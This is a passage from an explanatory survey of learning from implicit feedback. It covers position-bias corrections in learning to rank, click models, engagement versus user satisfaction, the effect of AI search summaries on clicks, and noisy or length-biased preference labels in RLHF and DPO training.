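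(The two-tower model, explained later in this section, learns one score for the document and another for its position.) The largest gain from any correction was 0.11, while changing from pointwise training to LambdaRank gained 0.69 with no correction. With two other sets of features, the corrections again made little difference.

All the pointwise corrections improved click prediction. With the two-tower model, the typical probability that the learner gave to what a user actually did rose from about 80.2% to 80.8%. So the corrections captured something real about how people click, but they improved the rankings little or not at all by the experts' standards.

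BM25, a formula from the 1990s that learns nothing from clicks, beat all of these rankers. It scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query, with more credit for rare words and an adjustment for length. Its rankings scored 9.544, compared with 6.693 for a random order. When the researchers gave the BM25 score to a learner as one of several text-matching features and trained it on clicks, the best result was only 7.810.

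Hager and colleagues also trained six language models on the clicks from scratch. The corrections had larger effects on these models, but did not always help. The two-tower model raised the pointwise score from 7.251 to 7.456, while weighting lowered it to 6.296, below the score for a random order. A listwise model with no correction scored highest of the six, at 8.478. Training each model took about 46 hours on four powerful processors, so the researchers could not tune them as thoroughly as the smaller rankers.

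Earlier competitions on Baidu's data had produced much better scores, but their entrants had little reason to test how much a correction contributed. *Overview of the NTCIR-17 Unbiased Learning to Rank Evaluation 2 (ULTRE-2) Task*, by Niu, Mao and colleagues, describes one such competition. According to Hager and colleagues, dual learning did better than uncorrected pointwise training in the organisers' own tests, but only marginally better than uncorrected listwise training. Anyone who compared dual learning only with pointwise training would have attributed to the correction a gain that came mostly from listwise training.

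### Competing explanations

The four estimates make the simplest explanation, that Baidu's users have no position bias to correct, very unlikely. More complicated behaviour, such as comparing a result with its neighbours, may add errors that the corrections miss. Hager and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because in simulations a position-based correction usually helped somewhat even when the simulated users followed another model.

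The researchers also thought position bias was probably identifiable, because different methods gave similar estimates. This agreement is reassuring only if the methods don't share an error. All four depend on the same or similar documents appearing at different ranks, and the researchers suspect that Baidu moved documents for reasons missing from the log, such as the searcher's circumstances. If Baidu ranked a document higher for the people who most wanted it, all four estimates could include some clicks caused by their greater interest as an effect of position.

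BM25's success could be due to the difference between the clicked and the graded documents. If nearly all of the ten results on a page contain the query's words, matching words do little to predict which result gets the click, and a learner trained on such pages may give them little weight. Among a thousand candidates, however, matching words separate useful documents from useless ones well. The queries also differ, since only about 13% of the graded queries appeared in the retest's training data.

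Baidu's own ranker may also have left little to learn. Hager and colleagues noticed that the learners with the best scores tended to order results much as Baidu already did. Position may already have been a good sign of relevance, as in the simulations with a stronger ranker, so removing its influence would discard useful information along with the bias.

The last explanation is that users and experts want different things. An expert sees only the query, while a searcher may have just tried two other queries and be looking for something specific. The experts' guidelines rewarded authority, which a searcher in a hurry may not check or care about. If so, a learner could get better at predicting what people choose without agreeing more with the experts, and both measurements would be correct. More clicks would make the estimate of users' choices more precise, but it still wouldn't be an estimate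 of the experts' grades.

The retest cannot separate these explanations, because they predict much the same result. Separating them would require clicks and grades for the same documents and queries, ideally with Baidu's own ranking scores. The retest also covers only one search engine. Weighting had beaten naive training on arXiv, but that was in a live test that used clicks to compare the rankers.

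### When a better production ranker makes learning worse

Several companies, including Airbnb and Yandex, correct for position with two-tower models. One neural network, or tower, scores the document's features, and the other scores its position and sometimes other things, such as the type of device. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into the probability of a click:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−(γ + θ))

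where γ is the score for relevance and θ is the score for position. After training, the engine ranks documents by γ alone. Earlier studies had reported that the better the production ranker was, the worse the two-tower model trained on its clicks became. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, set out to explain why.

They first worked out when the model is identifiable. Suppose one document always appears at rank 1 and another always at rank 2. We can add 1 to the second document's γ and subtract 1 from the θ of rank 2 without changing any click probability, so we cannot tell from the log which document is better. If the first document sometimes appears at rank 2 as well, we can no longer change the second document's γ alone. If we subtract any amount from the θ of rank 2, we have to add it to both documents' γ and subtract it from the θ of rank 1 too, which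 leaves the order of the documents unchanged.

The model can be identifiable even if some pairs of ranks are never swapped. Building on a proof by Chen and colleagues, the paper treats ranks as points and draws a line between two ranks if some document has appeared at both for the same query. If the lines connect all the points, the model is identifiable, apart from the constant that does not affect the order. Swaps between ranks 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3 are therefore enough to compare 1 with 3. The four-result example in the section on trust fails this test because no document appeared in both the top two ranks and the bottom two.

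Similar documents can take the place of swaps. If two documents with nearly the same features appear at ranks 1 and 2, and the relevance tower must give them nearly the same score, most of the difference in their clicks must come from position. The more smoothly the score changes with the features, the more closely this determines the position scores. This helps explain how a learner that uses features can succeed on a log with a fixed order. But with many features, documents are rarely very similar, and a deep network can give very different scores to those that are.

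In simulations with a million searches, models that used features recovered the position scores even when the engine always showed a query's results in the same order. A model with a separate γ for each pair of query and document failed until the engine swapped some results. These conditions were ideal because the simulated users clicked exactly as the models assumed.

### A missing feature that looks like position bias

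A lack of identifiability alone doesn't explain a gradual decline, because adding a few swaps should restore it. Hager and colleagues proved that if a two-tower model is identifiable and can represent users' behaviour exactly, the quality of the production ranker makes no difference once there is enough data. If the model can't represent the behaviour, its errors can correlate with the ranking.

Suppose that users look equally at ranks 1 and 2, and click new pages 40% of the time and old pages 20% of the time. The production ranker uses the pages' dates and always puts the new page first. The new model is trained without the dates, on click rates of 40% at rank 1 and 20% at rank 2. It attributes the difference to position bias, although there is none, and so gives too much weight to clicks at rank 2. If the ranker had ordered the pages at random, both ranks would have had a click rate of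 30%, and the model would have estimated no bias. Adding more searches from the production ranker does not help, because every search has the same link between date and rank.

The researchers tested three such mismatches. They fitted a linear model to users whose preferences were not linear, hid 36 of the ranker's 136 features from the model, and let the ranker sort documents by experts' grades that the features could not fully predict. In each case the position scores were somewhat wrong even with random rankings, and the errors grew as the order became more fixed.

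Some earlier studies had used the third arrangement to imitate a strong production ranker. In effect, their ranker used information that the learner lacked, so the harm they reported came partly from the design of the simulation. But real engines may create the same problem, for example through undocumented business rules that promote certain results. Baidu's ranker probably used information that the public log leaves out, so a similar error may have affected the retest.

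The best remedy is to give the model the missing information. When that isn't possible, the paper proposes weighting each showing of a result by one divided by the probability that the engine showed it at that rank. If the ranker puts the new page first 90% of the time, the raw click rates are 38% at rank 1 and 22% at rank 2. The weights make the two orders count equally, and both rates become 30%. In the simulations, this reduced the ranker's influence wherever the ranking had some randomness. It could not help when the order never changed, and it did not fix the errors that the model would have made even with random rankings.

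### Click models under a changed ranker

A wrong split between relevance and position may go unnoticed until the engine changes its ranking. The two explanations for results A and B above predict the same clicks as long as B stays at rank 3. If a new ranker moves B to rank 1, one explanation predicts a click rate of 60% and the other 20%. Testing a click model on more searches with the old ranker would not show which explanation it had learned.

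Deffayet and colleagues studied this problem in *Evaluating the Robustness of Click Models to Policy Distributional Shift* (2023). They found that a click model trained under a strong production ranker can rank documents well without correctly separating relevance from bias, according to a later paper on two-tower models by Hager and colleagues. A good nDCG score therefore doesn't prove that the model's propensities are right or that its predictions will hold under a different ranker.

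Two recent methods address this weakness in different ways. Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, adapt a technique from economics and first released their work in June 2025. Their method has two stages:

1. A model predicts where the old ranker would place each result from the result's features. The difference between the actual rank and the predicted one is the residual. If the features suggest rank 4 and the result stood at rank 2, the residual is −2.
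2. A second model predicts clicks from the features together with some extra terms. Each term multiplies the residual by how far one of the features is from its average. If a product has been on sale for 2 years and the average is 5, the term for age is (2 − 5) × (−2) = 6.

The residual is the part of a search result's position that its features do not explain, which might come from chance, personalisation or other influences. Islam and colleagues point out that it cannot correct the bias by itself, because it may also reflect things that attract clicks. They therefore use a method from the economist Lewbel, which requires the old ranker to be less predictable for some kinds of search result than for others. For example, rankings might vary more for new products or rare queries. They found such differences in predictability in common ranking datasets.

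The method needs neither propensities nor deliberate swaps, and it works with pointwise, pairwise and listwise training. It also includes a way to remove position bias from the clicks used to choose a learner's settings. Earlier methods often chose settings using biased clicks, or grades that a real engine might not have. Islam and colleagues report that the method beat existing corrections on benchmark and industrial data. Its guarantee rests on assumptions about the old ranker's errors rather than about how users look at a page, and assumptions about those errors may be just as hard to verify.

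In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (July 2026), Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis instead try to show how uncertain the estimates are. Their model uses beta distributions to give a range of plausible values for each relevance and examination probability. Two estimates of relevance could both have a mean of 0.6, but one might have a typical error of 0.20 and the other 0.07. An ordinary click model would give 0.6 in both cases.

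The researchers tested it on 100,000 simulated searches with five results each. It predicted clicks on new queries better than an ordinary position-based model, and its distributions for the examination probabilities were centred close to the true values. When they used it to predict how many clicks other rankers would get, its errors were about as large as the ordinary model's, but the width of each distribution usually gave some indication of them. In a few cases the whole distribution missed the true value.

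The model treats relevance and examination as independent, so it cannot fully express an ambiguity like B's. It can represent uncertainty about B's relevance and about the visibility of rank 3, but not that one must be low if the other is high. Its training method also tends, in theory, to shrink each distribution to a single point, and the researchers know of no objective test of whether the widths are right. The simulated users followed the position-based model exactly, so the tests do not show whether the distributions would widen when real users behave differently.

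## Clicks without satisfaction, and satisfaction without clicks

On Baidu's log, correcting for position made clicks easier to predict but hardly brought the rankings closer to the experts' grades. Part of the reason may be that users click before they see the page, so even unbiased clicks show which pages they expected to be useful rather than which ones were.

Weighting can correct for bias in how a log records clicks, but it can't show whether people found the page useful once they had opened it. Weighted clicks measure what Wang and Pregibon (2010), in *User browsing models*, call perceived relevance, which is the probability that someone who has looked at a result will click on it.

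Suppose that result C has an enticing summary and a poor page, while D has a plain summary and a good page:

| | C, at rank 3 | D, at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who look at it | 1 in 3 | Everyone |
| Click after looking | 60% | 40% |
| Find the page useful after clicking | 30% | 80% |
| Raw click rate | 20% | 40% |
| Weighted click rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Find it useful, out of all who look | 18% | 32% |

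Ranking by raw clicks correctly puts D first, but only because position bias happens to offset the effect of C's enticing summary. Weighting the clicks removes the position bias and puts C first. The weighted rates accurately measure what people choose, and more searches would only confirm them.

### Summaries that attract clicks

Search engines often bold the words of a query in titles and summaries. In *Beyond position bias* (2010), Yue, Patel and Roehrig asked whether attractive summaries make results seem more relevant than they are. *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search* (White and Horvitz, 2013) reports that they defined attractiveness by the bolded terms in the title and summary. A blog post about the work, *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), describes A/B tests, in which an engine shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users. In experiments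 on Google's search engine, Yue and colleagues found substantial evidence that people favour results with more attractive titles.

A title that contains many of the query's words may also belong to a better page, and the engine may have ranked it higher for that reason. Comparing click rates in an ordinary log would mix the effect of bold type with the effects of page quality and rank. An A/B test that changes only the bold type isolates its effect, because the page and its rank are the same for both groups.

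Sarvi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Outlier Bias on User Clicks*, controlled for position more simply, by always placing the item they were studying at rank 4. They changed only its neighbours, so that it stood out in one version of the page and blended in in the other. For one query, its click rate was 94.4% when it stood out and 16.6% when it did not. For another, the rates were 88.0% and 9.1%. Participants also looked at the item for longer when it stood out. The researchers had given them the queries, and people with a need of their own might be harder to distract. But no weight based on rank could correct the difference, because it would multiply both click rates by the same number, and the item would still score more than five times as high when it stood out.

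White and Horvitz found that people who searched for a symptom were significantly more likely to examine and click results whose captions (the title, summary and web address) contained alarming terms such as "heart attack" or "medical emergency", whatever the rank. They used Clarke and colleagues' method for finding click inversions, where a result gets more clicks than the one above it. Position bias favours the upper result, so something else must have drawn people to the lower one. The lower result could still be the better page, so an inversion alone does not prove that the caption misled anyone.

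A frightening caption can draw clicks, which lead an engine that learns from them to rank the result higher, where it draws more clicks. White and Horvitz found that captions naming serious conditions usually appeared near the top of the results and often did not match the content of the pages, and they attributed much of their high placement to past clicks. The order matters because about a quarter of web searchers in an earlier study had taken the order of results for symptoms as a ranking of how likely the diseases were.

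White and Horvitz suggest giving less weight to clicks that seem to come from anxiety. This might break the loop, but someone has to decide which clicks those are, and they can't tell from the log. A person with chest pain, for example, may have good reason to read about heart attacks first.

Human judgments are not necessarily less biased than clicks. In *Domain bias in web search*, Ieong and colleagues ran a blind test and found that a website's name reversed people's opinion of which page was more relevant about 25% of the time. White and Horvitz note that this bias appears in human judgments as well as in clicks, so a ranker could learn it from either. The bias is not always an error, because a site's reputation is some evidence of the quality of its pages.

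### Time on the page

What people do after a click, such as how quickly they return to the results, gives some evidence about the page itself. Engineers often count a click as a sign of satisfaction only if the user stays on the page for a minimum time, commonly 30 seconds, or does not return to the results.

This corrects well for enticing summaries. If everyone who finds a page useful stays and everyone else comes straight back, C gets 18 satisfied clicks for every 100 people who look at it and D gets 32, which correctly puts D back above C.

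It fails when good pages are quick to use. Suppose that two pages give the time of a train, one in a clear table and the other somewhere in a long text:

| | Clear table | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Find the time of the train | 900 | 600 |
| Find it and stay at least 30 seconds | 180 | 540 |
| Fail to find it but stay at least 30 seconds | 0 | 200 |
| Satisfied clicks under the 30-second rule | 180 | 740 |

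The worse page wins by four to one. The ratio would stay the same with more visitors, and an engine trained on it would learn to favour pages that waste people's time. Engineers can use a shorter limit for simple questions, but they need some other evidence of satisfaction to know where to set it.

The engine also measures only the time between a click and the next action it can record, and the user may spend part of that time on something other than reading, such as a phone call. These interruptions affect all pages about equally, so they average out. Sessions that end on a page are harder to interpret, because the user doesn't return whether they found the answer or gave up. Time on a page doesn't filter out alarming medical pages, since a frightened reader may stay for a long time.

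### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Social networks rank posts by similar signals. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether the user would reply, share it or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users said they wanted the tweets the algorithm chose.

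The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed, which Twitter's chronological feed would have shown. Each participant then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, so neither feed benefited from position. The questions covered the emotions in the tweet, its politics and whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it.

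The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations. One standard deviation is how much the answers about chronological tweets typically varied.

| Participants' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
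| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, effects of these sizes would mean that a political tweet from the algorithm was angrier than a chronological one about 70% of the time, but that readers wanted it more only about 45% of the time. Over all tweets, they would want the algorithm's choice more about 52% of the time. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted, and for politics it was misleading. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed, so anyone who judged the feeds by time alone would have concluded that users were happier with the algorithm.

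Comparing the algorithm's feed with a chronological one helps control for whom people choose to follow. Without that comparison, angry tweets in the algorithm's feed might have meant only that people followed angry accounts. The control is imperfect because the algorithm also influences whom people follow.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet a score of 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring out of about twenty. This feed had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's.

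But the feed was calmer mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and their removal accounted for almost all of the drop in partisanship. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between this feed and the algorithm's. Asking people about their preferences removed some errors that came from impulsive engagement, but on reflection people also wanted to hear from those who agreed with them.

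The researchers reduced this problem by putting tweets without hostility first when scores were equal, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without adding more from the reader's own side. It also means that the designers, not only the users, decided what the feed should contain.

The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so it may not show what a platform could do with all its tweets. A larger pool might include polite tweets from political opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Platforms rarely have such answers to train on, because few users fill in surveys or press a button to reject a post, while everyone leaves a record of engagement.

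### Searches that end without a click

A satisfied user may click nothing when the results page itself answers the question. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries a language model writes at the top of the page, have made this more common for some kinds of query. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) measured what people did after searching, using the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. The records included 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

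| What users did | With an AI summary | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Most of the remaining visits led to another Google search or to a site that was not among the links on the page.

Google has long said that its AI summaries do not take clicks away from websites. Thubron wrote in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* that Pew's study proved the company wrong, but the study did not assign summaries at random. They appeared for 60% of queries that began with a question word, and for 53% of queries with ten words or more, compared with 8% of those with one or two words. People may click less on results for questions even when no summary appears.

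An invented example shows how much this could matter. Of 1,000 searches, 200 are questions and 800 are not. People click on a result in 4% of the questions and 16% of the other searches, whether or not there is a summary. If summaries appear for 120 of the questions and 60 of the other searches, the click rate is 8% with a summary and about 15% without, the same as in Pew's data, even though the summaries have no effect. But people would have to click only a quarter as often on questions as on other searches, which seems like a large difference, so summaries probably do reduce clicks. Measuring how much of the gap they cause would take an experiment that hides them from a random share of users.

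The classification also contains some error because Pew Research Center did not see the pages that people saw. A scraping service repeated each search between 7 and 17 April, and by then Google may have added or removed a summary. This would tend to make the two groups look more alike.

The figures also don't measure how many people were satisfied. Pew counted a session as ended when someone left the browser for at least five seconds, and that person may have found the answer in the summary or given up.

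### What rarer clicks do to the training data

The simplest effect of fewer clicks is more random error. If an engine gets clicks on 8% of searches instead of 15%, it needs almost twice as many searches to collect the same number. This hardly matters for popular queries. But *Mining Search Engine Clickthrough Log for Matching N-gram Features* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2009), a paper from Yahoo, pointed out that clicks were already scarcest for new pages and long queries, because the same query and page rarely occur together. Long queries are also the most likely to produce a summary, which makes clicks on them even rarer.

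The missing clicks can also introduce bias. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who type a query want a quick fact and click page F, while 30 want a detailed guide and click page G. A summary now gives the fact, and 60 of the 70 leave without clicking. F gets 10 clicks and G gets 30, so an engine that learns from clicks will rank G first, and data from more searches will reinforce that order. The order may be right for people who still need a link, but it is wrong for a results page without a summary, or for judging which source answers the query best for most people. If the engine also used these clicks to choose the summary's sources, F could be dropped as a source because its answer satisfied people without a click.

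Even when a summary satisfies everyone equally often, the engine has to change its corrections. The affine correction treats a missing click at the top as evidence against the result. In the earlier example, a result of relevance 0.4 gets clicks from 65% of users at rank 1 and 11.4% at rank 5, and the correction turns both rates into 0.4. If a summary satisfies 40% of users before they click, the rates fall to 39% and 6.8%. The corrected scores become −0.12 at rank 1 and 0.18 at rank 5, so the engine would mark the result down for being at the top. The engine can fix this by measuring the correction's values separately on pages with summaries, as long as the summary satisfies the same share of people whichever result they would have clicked, which is not true for F and G.

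One of Osmot's rules has a similar weakness. If the user clicked nothing on an earlier results page, the rule counts that against the page's top results. But if the page had a summary, the user may have got a good answer from it and gone on to a related question.

Search engines can look for other signs of satisfaction, such as whether the user searches again or how long the summary stays on the screen. These are ambiguous in the same ways as time on a page, and they also don't show whether the summary misled the user. People can often tell when a page they have opened is bad, but someone who believes a confident, wrong summary will stop searching, just as they would after reading a correct one.

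## Wrong and biased comparisons in the training of language models

People decide what to click before they have read the page. Developers of language models can avoid this problem by paying annotators to read two full answers to the same request and choose the better one. Every annotator sees both answers, so nobody has to estimate which ones they looked at. But annotators can still choose carelessly, and many of them may prefer answers that are long or sound confident.

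### How comparisons train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and then to imitate example answers. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developers record which answer in each pair they preferred.
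2. The developers train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.
3. A training algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

The reward model relies on a formula by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If R is an answer's score, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

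Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88% of the time. The lead equals the log-odds of winning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing.

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Suppose k of n annotators prefer A, and let P be the formula's probability for A. As A's lead grows, the logarithm of the probability of these choices changes at the rate k − nP, so it is highest when P = k/n. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, the lead that makes their choices most probable is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

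In the third step, the language model might get high scores by producing strange text unlike anything the annotators judged. PPO therefore maximises the score minus a penalty, λ × KL. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the old one to write the new model's answers. Singhal and colleagues normally set λ to 0.04, so a KL divergence of 10 lowers the reward by 0.4 points.

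Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It takes the probability that the model being trained writes an answer, divides it by the probability under the model before this training, and defines the answer's score as β times the logarithm of that ratio. It then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to these scores. Suppose β is 0.5 and the model has become twice as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. The preferred answer's score is then higher by 0.5 × (ln 2 + ln 2) = 0.69, and the formula gives a two-thirds probability that it is chosen over the rejected one.

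### How often annotators disagree with experts

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published error rates for such comparisons. It cites 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues in which 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences were noisy, meaning they conflicted with a more trusted judgment such as an expert's. Reward models had error rates of 21% to 37%.

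Such rates combine the effects of carelessness, shared bias and real differences of opinion. If 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, two annotators chosen at random will disagree 42% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

### Random flips

Suppose that 70% of annotators truly prefer A to B, but 20% of all labels flip at random, perhaps because people press the wrong button. A then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons. In general, if a share p of annotators prefer A and a share ε of labels flip, A wins

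½ + (1 − 2ε) × (p − ½)

The better answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, much as the better result does under click noise. But the flips reduce A's lead in score from 0.85 to 0.49.

This shrinkage can do harm when a reward model scores a new combination of features, because flips shrink large leads more than small ones. Suppose 99% of annotators reject an answer with a dangerous mistake when it is otherwise as good as its rival, and 70% prefer an answer that has one of four minor virtues, such as a clear layout, when all else is equal. The mistake is worth −4.6 on the log-odds scale and each virtue 0.85, so a dangerous answer with all four virtues should lose by about 1.2 to a safe answer with none.

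If 20% of the labels flip, the measured values become −1.35 and 0.49. A reward model that adds them up would score the dangerous answer 0.6 higher than the safe one. Collecting more comparisons of single features would not correct this, but comparing dangerous, well-presented answers directly with safe, plain ones would help.

### Simulated teachers for robots

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested how well simulated robots learn from imperfect comparisons. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four, pressing a button and sweeping an object into place. In place of a human teacher, a program compared two short clips of the robot's behaviour. It used the task's true reward, which the learner never saw. The researchers gave the program one weakness at a time:

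- The mistaken teacher flips 10% of its labels.
- The random teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so most of its errors involve clips of similar quality.
- The short-sighted teacher gives each moment in a clip 0.9 times the weight of the next one. In the walking tasks, where clips have 50 steps, the first step counts about 0.6% as much as the last.
- Two other teachers skip a pair when both clips are poor, or declare a tie when they are almost equally good.

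Lee and colleagues trained robots with two learning methods and ran each test ten times. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, even if the teacher skipped pairs or declared ties, but they often did badly with the mistaken and random teachers. A common remedy, label smoothing, made little difference. It trains the reward model to give each recorded choice a 95% probability instead of 100%.

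Two things may explain why the 10% of random flips did not average out as they should in theory. First, the main learning method had at most 500 to 2,000 comparisons in the walking tasks, and each pair got only one label, so no other labels for the same pair could outvote a mistake. Second, the Bradley-Terry formula is a poor fit for the mistaken teacher's labels. If one clip leads by 5, the formula gives a wrong label a probability of only 0.7%. When 10% of labels are wrong, the best-fitting lead is just ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Lee and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

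The short-sighted teacher's errors are systematic. It may rank a robot that stumbles early and recovers above one that walks well but wobbles at the end, and repeating the comparison would give the same result. *RIME* (2024), which presents a later method for learning from noisy preferences, uses several of the same teachers.

### Noise in language-model training

Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with language models, on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They then had a smaller language model, with 770 million parameters, write eight answers to each request, and paired the answers at random. They labelled the pairs using the large model's scores, added errors to the labels, and trained the small model on them with DPO.

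The researchers tried three kinds of error. The first flipped labels at random, the second made mistakes more often when the two answers were close in quality, and the third added random error to each answer's score. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm, measured by how often the trained model's answers scored higher than the original model's.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% but was harmful at 50%, where the labels carried no information.

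Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the better answer's lead by 1 − 2ε but leaves the random variation about the same for close pairs. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², which helps explain why the damage accelerates.

| Labels flipped | Wins for an answer that 70% prefer | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 1 |
| 10% | 66% | 1.6 |
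| 20% | 62% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 54% | 25 |
| 45% | 52% | 100 |

Gao and colleagues then looked for remedies. Keeping the model closer to its starting point did not help in general, and neither did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Removing pairs whose answers were close in quality helped considerably with the second and third kinds of error, even when it discarded more than half of the data.

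Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong overall, and that errors are more likely when the two scores are close. With the researchers' settings for summaries, a pair whose scores differ by 0.2 has a 44% chance of a wrong label, while a pair whose scores differ by 2 has a 10% chance. Dropping the close pairs therefore lowers the error rate among the remaining pairs. This doesn't work when labels are flipped at random, because every pair then has the same 20% chance of a wrong label.

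This filter had an unrealistic advantage because it used the same reward model that defined the correct answers. A developer would have to use a less accurate one. All three kinds of error in the experiment were also random, so the finding that only the error rate matters does not cover shared bias, where annotators make the same mistake.

### A loss that corrects for flips

If developers know how often labels flip, they can correct for it. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for a label and L′ the loss for the opposite label. Their corrected loss is

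[(1 − ε) × L − ε × L′] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why it works, let L now stand for the loss on the true label. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε, and wrong with probability ε, in which case L and L′ trade places. The average of the top line is

(1 − ε) × [(1 − ε)L − εL′] + ε × [(1 − ε)L′ − εL] = [(1 − ε)² − ε²] × L = (1 − 2ε) × L

Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L, the loss that clean labels would have given.

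In the example with 20% flips, A wins 62 of 100 comparisons. The corrected loss counts each label 1.33 times and subtracts 0.33 for the opposite label. A's total becomes 62 × 1.33 − 38 × 0.33 = 70 and B's becomes 30, which match the true preferences. Like the affine correction for trust bias, the method subtracts the expected false votes and then rescales. Conservative DPO, an earlier method based on label smoothing, adds 0.2 of the opposite label instead. This gives A about 57 votes and further narrows the gap between A and B.

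Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss on film reviews. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue the opening of a review with positive text, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true scores. They used 10,000 comparisons and flipped 40% of the labels. The table shows the average score after 1,000 training steps.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
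| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| DPO with the corrected loss | 0.99 |

The standard deviation for ordinary DPO was 0.32, about what we would expect if one review in eight were clearly negative and the rest clearly positive. The same correction also helped when the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used PPO, raising the average score from 0.78 to 0.94.

These results come from an easy task with flips that matched the assumed noise model exactly. The researchers also removed pairs with nearly equal scores. The gain was smaller on a set of real dialogues. With a 7-billion-parameter model and ε set to 0.1, the corrected loss improved on the starting model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO.

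The proof assumes the flip rate is known, and the researchers suggest tuning it on held-out data in practice. Overestimating the rate is riskier than underestimating it, which only leaves the preferred answer's lead too small. Suppose that 95% of annotators prefer A and 10% of labels flip, so that A wins 86% of comparisons. Correcting for 20% flips would give A (0.86 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 110% of the vote, and training would keep widening A's lead unless something else stopped it. Similarly, a search engine that uses propensities to correct for bias does more harm by correcting too much than too little.

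### When annotators share a taste for length

Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Unbiased annotators would choose the short answer 62% of the time. If all the annotators favor length, and this adds 0.8 to the long answer, the short one is 0.3 behind and they choose it only 43% of the time.

With 100 independent labels, the short answer still has about a 7% chance of getting a majority. With 1,000 labels, the chance is about one in a million. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would raise the short answer's share to 46%, and the corrected loss would bring it back to 43%, which makes the wrong order clearer.

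Developers could subtract the 0.8 if they knew it, but it is harder to measure than position bias. A search engine can move the same result from rank 1 to rank 5, whereas a longer answer usually has different content too. Annotators may prefer the longer answer because it tells them more. Developers can't tell from the comparisons alone how much of the preference is for useful detail and how much is for length itself.

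Singhal and colleagues studied the effect of training on such preferences, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human annotators' judgments of answers to general questions. Stack uses votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD uses artificial dialogues in which a model was prompted to make one answer worse. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

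| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the fourth row, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared scores before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, scores within each group hardly improved, so almost all of the higher reward came from longer answers.

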